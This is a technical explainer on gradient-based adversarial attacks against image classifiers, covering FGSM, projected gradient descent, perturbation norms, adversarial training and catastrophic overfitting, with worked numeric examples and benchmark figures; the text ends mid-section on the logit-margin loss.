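# How gradient-based attacks find adversarial examples, and how many they can find for one image

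## What is an adversarial example, and what can a white-box attacker see and change?

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning classifier gets wrong, though it lies within a stated distance of an input the classifier gets right. In the best-known cases, someone adds a faint pattern to the pixels of a photograph that a neural network labels correctly. The new image looks the same to a person, but the network puts it in another class. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes this as evasion, meaning an attack on a trained model through its inputs. Well-known cases of evasion include stop signs that vision systems took for speed-limit signs.

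Attackers usually search for the pattern that fools an image classifier by using the gradient, which developers also use to train networks. The standard gradient-based attacks are the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Each run on an image returns at most one changed image. Determining how many others would have worked equally well is a separate and harder problem.

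### Images, logits and the gradient

A digital image is a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h by w pixels has hw brightness values, and a colour image has 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The colour images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a vector of 3,072 numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for the 1,000-class ImageNet set, has 150,528. Image files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, as most of the literature does. Below, x is the clean image, y is its correct class, and δ is the perturbation, a vector of the same length as x. The changed image is x + δ.

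The classifier turns x into one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss, written L(x, y), is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41. The loss is close to 0 when the classifier is confident and correct, and it grows without limit as the probability of the correct class shrinks toward 0.

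During training, a developer computes how the loss changes with each weight of the network and shifts the weights to lower it. An attacker swaps the roles. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries. Backpropagation, the procedure that yields the gradient in training, yields this one efficiently too, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For a small perturbation,

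L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(x, y),

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. If the entry for one pixel value is +2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. The approximation gets worse as δ grows, which is why some attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

### How to measure a perturbation

The literature mostly uses three norms to define a "small" perturbation. Suppose an attacker changes a grey image of three pixels from levels 100, 150 and 200 to 103, 146 and 200. The perturbation is (+3, −4, 0).

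- The L0 norm counts the values that changed: 2.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value: 4.

(For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels under L0, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all move adds 1 to their count and 3 to a count of values.)

The budget, ε, is the largest norm that the attacker's change to the image may have. An L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, but a value of 3 can only become 0 to 11 because the result must still be a valid image.

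A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, well beyond the L2 budget of 0.5 that is usual for the same dataset. Spread evenly over the image, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of only about 2.3 levels per value, but it also allows a change of 100 levels to a single value, far more than the 8 levels allowed by the L∞ budget.

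*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, set the budgets that most later work has adopted: 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. These limits come from earlier papers, which chose them so that the true class of the image should not change, but an observer might still notice the change. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 unrealistically strong because even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the images that the benchmark's standard attack produces at that size. This is a fair objection if the attack needs to go undetected, though an attacker who knew of the detector could try to evade it too. Much smaller changes can also make an undefended network misclassify an image. In one extreme ImageNet case, Carlini and Wagner changed only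 the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

A norm is only a rough stand-in for what real attackers can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but still defend their use. They argue that a model that fails against such small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, although withstanding the small changes doesn't guarantee any broader robustness.

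### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has access to the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute the logits and the gradient for any input, as often as the available computing power allows. NIST's definition also includes access to the training data and any defences. The attacker cannot change the weights, but can change every pixel value of the test image within the budget. These changes are made directly in the image file, with no camera or printer in between.

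Carlini and colleagues justify giving a white-box attacker this much access by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may be class scores or just the predicted label. Still, NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the real target.

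Attackers also differ in what they count as success. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one wrong class chosen in advance, so every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The difficulty of a targeted attack varies considerably with the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest and a random one. Outside image recognition, attackers often want only one kind of error. For example, a malware author wants malicious files to be classified as harmless.

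### Two optimisation problems

An attacker can put the search in either of two ways. The first fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging perturbation inside it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The double inequality applies to every pixel value separately. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent work on this problem. The second fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

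minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to x + δ being misclassified and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The minimum-distance problem is to find the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image or, in a targeted attack, classify it as the target t. The Carlini-Wagner attack tries to solve this problem. With an exact solution, we would know which budgets allow adversarial examples. If the smallest successful perturbation has norm 0.02, adversarial examples exist for any budget of 0.02 or more and for none below it.

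The fixed-budget problem has a subtler defect, because maximising the loss doesn't always produce a wrong answer. If one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each, the loss is 0.92, but the classifier is still right. If another gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55, the loss is only 0.80, but the classifier is wrong. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would select the first perturbation over the second, even though only the second fools the classifier. In practice, raising the loss usually moves the classifier towards a wrong answer, and some attacks replace the loss with a function of the gap between logits.

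Both formulations go back to 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and posed the minimum-distance problem in L2, with a target class. The constraint "x + δ has class t" is awkward for a gradient method, since the predicted class jumps from one value to another and has no useful slope. They replaced it with a penalty and minimised a weighted sum. In Carlini and Wagner's restatement of it, the sum is

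c · ‖δ‖² + L(x + δ, t), subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The loss is now measured against the target class t, so lowering it moves the image towards t. A large constant c keeps the perturbation small but may leave the image short of the target, while a small c reaches the target with a larger change than necessary. The method therefore tries several values of c and keeps the successful image closest to the original. For each value, it runs a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel within its permitted range. L-BFGS is an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. Because a network's loss surface has many local minima, the perturbation it finds is only approximately minimal and may be larger than the smallest possible one.

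Szegedy and colleagues ran the search on AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, and made it label a varied set of photographs as ostriches. Over 64 images, the average root-mean-square change per pixel value was about 0.0065, or less than two levels out of 255. Goodfellow and colleagues later wrote that the search took too much computation to repeat inside a training loop, and they introduced the fast gradient sign method as a faster alternative.

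Security researchers studied similar attacks independently, and had worked on the problem for longer. According to NIST, Dalvi and colleagues, and also Lowd and Meek, showed in 2004 that spammers could evade linear spam filters. Biggio, Corona and colleagues described a gradient-based attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that they posted online in 2017. The attack targets classifiers that give each file a score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. It lowers the score by gradient descent and, whenever a step goes beyond the permitted distance, moves the point back to the edge of the allowed region. This is the fixed-budget problem, with the classifier's score in place of the loss. They made the score as low as possible instead of stopping just below zero, because a defender could catch a file that barely passed by slightly changing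 the threshold. They tested the method on handwritten digits and on malware in PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack has tried to change each one within the budget. It can be higher than the share of inputs that have no adversarial example within the budget, because the attack may miss one that exists, but it can't be lower.

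In adversarial training, the developer generates new adversarial examples throughout training and trains the model on them with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a nested problem. The inner problem is to maximise the loss by attacking the current model, and the outer problem is to minimise the resulting loss by adjusting the weights.

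Adversarial training gives only partial protection and somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the figures for all 186 adversarially trained models in four sections of the RobustBench leaderboard and compared each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy against ordinary model |
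|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and barely changes the other gaps. The means also include both old and new models. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

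### Existence, discovery and number

Whether an image has an adversarial example within a given budget depends on the network and the image, not on whether an attack has found one. It is very hard to check. At 8/255, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² neighbours that an ordinary image file could store, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy under a norm budget is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

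Finding an adversarial example also depends on the attack. The second-placed CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench scored 75.28% under the benchmark's standard set of attacks, but 73.10% under an attack that worked around a processing step the model's designers had added. On a test set of 10,000 images, the difference is about 218 images whose adversarial examples the standard attacks missed.

Robust accuracy does not measure how many adversarial examples an image has, since it counts an image as a failure after one successful attack. Szegedy and colleagues raised the question of how many there are in 2013 but did not answer it. They had noticed that random sampling around an image hardly ever hits an adversarial example, although optimisation finds one near almost every image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the line but take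 up no length. The comparison cannot be exact for a network whose logits vary continuously. If such a network clearly misclassifies one point, it also misclassifies every point close enough to it, so the adversarial set has some volume and, unless pixel values are rounded, infinitely many members. A count therefore needs a definition, for example the number of adversarial images on the 256-level grid, the share of allowed perturbations that succeed, or the number of independent directions in which an attack can go.

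## How does the fast gradient sign method find an example in one step?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every value in the image by the full budget, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The attacker then sets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and it always returns the same output for a given image and label.

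### Deriving the step

A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about δ · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. FGSM treats this approximation as exact and picks the δ that makes δ · g as large as the L∞ budget ε allows. The budget limits each value's change separately, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ independently. The product δᵢgᵢ can't exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that limit when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). The predicted rise in the loss is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Clipping the values to the valid range keeps the solution optimal under the approximation, because each value still moves as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss.

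For an image of three values with loss gradient (2, −0.5, 0.1) and an L∞ limit of 0.03, FGSM adds (0.03, −0.03, 0.03). The predicted rise in the loss is 0.03 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.078. The third value moves as far as the first, although it has only a twentieth of the effect, because the limit applies to each value separately and moving the third less would not let the first move more.

An L2 budget works differently, since all the values share it. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, δ · g is at most the length of δ times the length of g, and it reaches that maximum when δ points along the gradient itself. The best step is then

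δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

The perturbation in the example has an L2 length of 0.052. An attacker with an L2 budget of that size would add about (0.050, −0.013, 0.003), for a predicted rise of 0.107. This rise is larger than the example's because the first value changes by more than the L∞ budget allows. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compares this L2 version with other one-step attacks.

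### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at the method through an argument about linear models. Suppose a classifier computes the score w · x + b and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The gradient of the loss is a multiple of the weight vector w. FGSM subtracts ε · sign(w) from an image with a positive score, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the image has n values and the average absolute weight is m, the score falls by εmn.

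If every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and the budget is 8/255, each value of a CIFAR-10 image shifts the score by only 0.0003, but all 3,072 together shift it by 0.96. If every value instead moves by 8/255 in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is εm√n, or 0.017, about 55 times smaller.

In a two-class linear model, FGSM solves the fixed-budget problem exactly. It succeeds on a correctly classified image whenever the budget allows a shift in the score larger than the score's distance from zero. If it fails, the image has no adversarial example within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear model (logistic regression) trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. A budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

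They then used the same step on models with more than two classes, including neural networks, where it is only an approximation.

| Model | Test set | Budget | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. These figures are of historical interest only, because the models had no defence and the budgets were generous. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 of 255 levels. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that each pixel roughly records ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with today's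 8/255.

### Where one step goes wrong

FGSM finds the point with the highest loss in the allowed region if the gradient is the same throughout that region. If the loss surface curves, the gradient at the clean image can lead FGSM to the wrong point. Suppose that along the FGSM direction the loss changes by 2t − 50t², where t is the distance moved. The loss rises by 0.02 at t = 0.02, returns to its starting level at t = 0.04 and is 0.025 below that level at t = 0.05. FGSM with a budget of 0.05 goes straight to the last point, where the loss is lower than at the clean image. With many pixels, the signs of the gradient entries can also flip along the way, so a different corner of the allowed region may have the highest loss.

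This overshooting appears in real networks. Kurakin and colleagues used a one-step attack on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell from 78.4% on clean images to 30.8% with a budget of 2 levels out of 255 and 27.2% with a budget of 8, but rose to 29.5% with a budget of 16. A perfect attack could never do worse with a larger budget, since it could still use every smaller perturbation.

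That experiment used the targeted version of FGSM, which lowers the loss for a chosen class t instead of raising the loss for the correct one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)).

Kurakin and colleagues targeted either a random class or the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The accuracies above count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, even if it isn't the target class. Ordinary FGSM produced error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 levels. Taking many small steps toward the least likely class produced errors on more than 99% of images.

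FGSM has an advantage when the attacker can't see the target's weights. When each pixel could change by up to 16 levels, 56% to 58% of the FGSM examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a copy trained from a different random start, compared with 13% to 15% for the repeated least-likely-class attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks may produce examples that are too closely fitted to one network's weights.

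### Label leaking

Goodfellow and colleagues also used FGSM for adversarial training, giving equal weight to clean images and FGSM examples. On MNIST, this cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM examples at ImageNet scale, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM examples, so the attack was making images easier to classify.

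Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. In the two-class linear case, the perturbation depends only on the label. It is −ε · sign(w) for every image of one class and the opposite for every image of the other. A network trained on such images can learn to classify them by the perturbation instead of by what the original image shows. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. By this test, the MNIST model from 2014 leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, too few for anyone to have noticed.

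The effect vanished when they used an iterative attack or a one-step attack that didn't need the true label, so they advised against using FGSM with true labels to measure robustness. Even without the leak, one-step training left networks vulnerable to iterative attacks. A network trained on least-likely-class examples got 74.5% right against the same one-step attack at 8 levels, but only 3.0% against the iterative version, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network.

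### Catastrophic overfitting

Developers kept returning to one-step training because FGSM needs only one extra gradient computation for every batch of training images, while a ten-step attack needs ten. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reported that FGSM training could match training with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack, if each attack began from a random point. The attacker adds uniform random noise within the budget, computes the gradient there, takes a sign step of length α and clips the total perturbation to the budget.

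Wong and colleagues also identified a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded an example on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at the points FGSM reaches. A network can do this by becoming robust across the whole allowed region, or by bending its loss surface so that the gradient leads FGSM to a harmless point. In the second case, the training examples stop being adversarial, but an attack that recomputes the gradient over several steps still finds the errors. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending by the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point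 nearby, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine fell sharply when the network's robustness collapsed.

They also found that the random start only postpones the problem. With the recommended step of 1.25ε, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Its main effect is to make the perturbation shorter on average, by about as much as cutting the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255. When they made that cut and left out the randomness, robust accuracy was 45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with full-length FGSM. (They stopped all three training runs early, before any collapse.)

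Recent work looks for the cause in three places:

- **The loss surface.** Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a collapsed network that had trained at 8/255. FGSM fooled it often with a step of 2/255 but rarely with a step of 6/255. They conclude that the network had fitted itself to one step length. Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar in 2016 and recommended drawing ε at random for each image.
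- **The perturbation.** He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the perturbation contains the label and comes to dominate the prediction, which makes the collapse a relative of label leaking. According to Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, label information from some images even works when transferred to others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. When they added a term to the training loss that pushed perturbations away from the average pattern for their class, a run that had ended at 0% under ten-step PGD ended at 34%.
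- **The weights.** Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches. Between two saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Training therefore had almost no reason to go back.

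These accounts are compatible, because Pan's explains why nothing stops the collapse and the others describe what the network has learned by the end of it. The evidence on labels is the least clear. Zhao and colleagues found that after a collapse the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, so any label pattern must be a small part of them.

The remedies address these causes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalises a network when its gradients at nearby inputs point in different directions. Teymourian and colleagues shorten the step when the gradient changes along it, and vary its length at random from one pixel value to the next. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, their method reached 35.54% robust accuracy, while two earlier remedies stayed below 2%. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images falls more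 than 8 points below its best. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks on RobustBench. Most come from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which retrained more than twenty methods on the same architecture.

| Training method | Robust accuracy (± standard deviation between runs) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 minutes |
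| FGSM with random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 94 minutes |
| Removing label information | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 minutes |
| Pan's weight reset | 50.45% ± 0.20 | 63 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM avoids a score near zero because the benchmark keeps each run's best checkpoint, which may predate a collapse. The two best fast methods in the table now nearly match PGD training in 37% and 54% of the time, though Chao Pan worked on both methods and the benchmark. There is also little evidence for the reset. It never triggered in three of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs. In the fourth, the network finished at 50.61% with the original reset threshold, but at 7.94% when a looser threshold delayed the reset by one epoch. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as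 53%.

### Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from FGSM's success that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and that a linear model with enough inputs is vulnerable too. In support, they moved one image along the FGSM direction and found that the logits of a maxout network followed nearly straight segments. They also tested a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model that is confident only near examples it has learned. FGSM still caused errors on 55.4% of MNIST images, but the network's average confidence in those errors was 1.2%.

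Tanay and Griffin (2016) raise the main objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argue that the attack's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself, so the ratio between them stays the same. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, even though the larger images had about fifty times as many pixels.

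This refutes the claim that more pixels are enough to make a classifier more vulnerable, but dimension can still matter. Enlarging a digit adds pixels that largely repeat their neighbours, so the clean score grows as fast as the attack's effect. If the pixels' contributions to the clean score mostly cancelled out, the score would grow more slowly than the attack's effect, and extra dimensions would help the attacker.

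Tanay and Griffin also built two classes of image for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker can reach its decision boundary only by turning the right half mid-grey, which a person would notice.

Their own explanation is that the boundary between classes can lie close to the data because it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose each input has two values. The first is +1 or −1 and gives the class, and the second always lies between −0.001 and 0.001. A classifier that adds 100 times the second value to the first and takes the sign of the sum classifies all such data correctly. Yet lowering the second value by 0.012 flips every input of the positive class. This classifier is linear and has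 only two dimensions, and its weakness comes from the large weight on a value that hardly varies in the data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, a 2019 paper, conjectures that adversarial training works by removing this tilt.

Catastrophic overfitting is also evidence against the linear explanation. In Pan's collapsed network, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the loss surface was far from linear at the scale of the budget, yet PGD could still find adversarial examples. Linearity does explain why a single gradient is often enough to find one.

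## How does projected gradient descent search within a fixed budget?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works on the same fixed-budget problem as FGSM but takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one. If a step leaves the allowed region, the attacker moves the image back to the nearest allowed point.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced a simple version called the basic iterative method. It starts at the clean image and repeats

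xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where clip brings every pixel value back to within ε of its clean value and into the valid range. They set the step α to 1 level out of 255. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 levels. A pixel value can then reach the edge of the budget with a few steps to spare.

They compared the basic iterative method with the one-step attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3 and budgets from 2 to 128 levels. As in their other ImageNet tests, the one-step attack gained little from larger budgets up to 32 levels, and it brought accuracy close to zero only at 128. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more at budgets below 48 levels but gained nothing from larger ones, where the one-step attack did better. That advantage matters little, because noise of that size can also make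 an image unrecognisable to people.

Kurakin and colleagues also gave exact figures for small random samples of images:

| Budget (levels) | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under basic iterative method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.3% | 28.4% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 26.5% |
| 16 | 36.3% | 28.4% |

Each figure comes from a separate sample of 102 images, so its standard error is 3 to 5 points. Only the gap at 4 levels is clearly larger than chance would explain. Other iterative attacks have done much better on the same architecture. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, used different images and a different step size, and fooled Inception v3 on 100.0% of images with an iterative attack and on 72.3% with FGSM.

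### The algorithm

Mądry and colleagues gave the attack its standard form:

1. Draw a random perturbation δ from the allowed region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α · sign(gradient) to δ.
4. Project δ, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed perturbation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and return x + δ.

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) broke well-known attacks into interchangeable parts in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. In their scheme, PGD differs from the basic iterative method only in its random start. The word "descent" comes from optimisation, where the usual task is to minimise a function. The attacker increases the loss by minimising its negative.

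For an L∞ budget, projection means clipping each entry separately:

δᵢ ← min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ)).

With a budget of 8 levels, a perturbation of (+11, −3) becomes (+8, −3). For an L2 budget, the attacker takes the L2 version of the FGSM step, adding α · g / ‖g‖₂. If δ is then longer than ε, the attacker rescales the whole vector:

δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂.

With an L2 budget of 0.5, the perturbation (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so the attacker halves it to (0.3, 0.4). Under either norm, the attacker also clips the pixel values to the valid range. Clipping never enlarges the perturbation, so the result stays within the budget.

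### Three steps on two pixels

Take an image of two grey pixels at levels 100 and 150, a classifier with two classes, and an L∞ budget of 8 levels. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels. Suppose the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit is

m = −2 + 0.4a + 0.2b − 0.05ab.

The classifier is wrong when m is above 0. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss rises whenever m rises, so its gradient has the same signs as the gradient of m, (0.4 − 0.05b, 0.2 − 0.05a).

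At the clean image, m is −2 and its gradient is (0.4, 0.2), so FGSM raises both pixels by 8 levels. This gives m = −2 + 3.2 + 1.6 − 3.2 = −0.4, and the classifier is still right. FGSM fails because of the last term in the formula, which means that raising the second pixel lowers m once the first has risen by more than 4 levels.

PGD with a step of 4 levels and a random start at (+1, −2) does the following:

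| Step | Perturbation before | m before | Gradient of m | After the sign step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+1, −2) | −1.9 | (0.5, 0.15) | (+5, +2) | (+5, +2) |
| 2 | (+5, +2) | −0.1 | (0.3, −0.05) | (+9, −2) | (+8, −2) |
| 3 | (+8, −2) | 1.6 | (0.5, −0.2) | (+12, −6) | (+8, −6) |

At the second step, the new gradient has a negative entry for the second pixel, so PGD now lowers that pixel instead of raising it. The classifier is wrong from this step on. The third step raises m to 2.4, where the correct class has a probability of 8%, compared with 88% for the clean image. The pixels end at levels 108 and 144.

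PGD can still fail from an unlucky start. From (−6, +7), the first step leads to (−2, +8), where the gradient for the first pixel is exactly zero and the second pixel is at its limit. The attack stays there, with m at −0.4, however many more steps it takes, so attackers often repeat PGD from several random starts.

### Step size, number of steps and cost

The farthest the attack can move a pixel value is the step size α times the number of steps. This distance must be at least 2ε for the attack to get from any starting point to any other allowed point. When Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, they took seven steps of 2 levels, so a pixel value could move 14 levels, slightly less than the allowed range's full width of 16. They used 20 steps for their hardest test. On MNIST, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3.

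Long steps cross the region quickly but can't settle on a peak, because a sign step moves every value by the full α even when the peak is closer than that. With very short steps, the attack may run out of steps before it reaches a high loss. A step of a quarter of the budget is a common compromise. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used this step size with 20 steps and three restarts on small networks trained to recognise items of clothing, and the loss levelled off before the last step. The average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies, so a flat curve doesn't show that a network is robust.

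Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size α, the loss levels off after a few steps unless α is extremely small, and that such small steps don't give a better final result. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, drew a new random step length for each pixel value at every step, between zero and twice the usual length. Against an MNIST network that Mądry's group had released, 100 random-length steps reduced accuracy to 91.68%, while 500 fixed-length steps reduced it to 91.91%. On CIFAR-10, the advantage of random lengths shrank from 1.1 percentage points after 20 steps to 0.1 after 100.

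Each step takes the same computation as a whole FGSM attack, one forward and one backward pass. PGD with 20 steps and three restarts needs 60 of each, and with 100 steps and 50 restarts it needs 5,000 of each. Each run also needs one more forward pass to check the final label. Chiang and colleagues save time by stopping the attack on an image as soon as the network misclassifies it, so most of the computation goes to the images that are hardest to attack.

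### Choice of loss

PGD can be used to increase any function of the logits that has a useful gradient. Cross-entropy is the usual choice, but the perturbation with the highest loss doesn't always cause a wrong answer, as the three-class example showed. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a CIFAR-10 image for which a perturbation with a loss of 1.196 left the prediction correct, while another with a loss of 1.057 caused a misclassification. In their tests on adversarially trained networks, PGD ended at a high-loss perturbation that failed on 1.5% to 3% of images, although another attack succeeded on those images with a lower loss.

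The main alternative is the logit margin, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one:

max(zᵢ for i ≠ y) − z_y.

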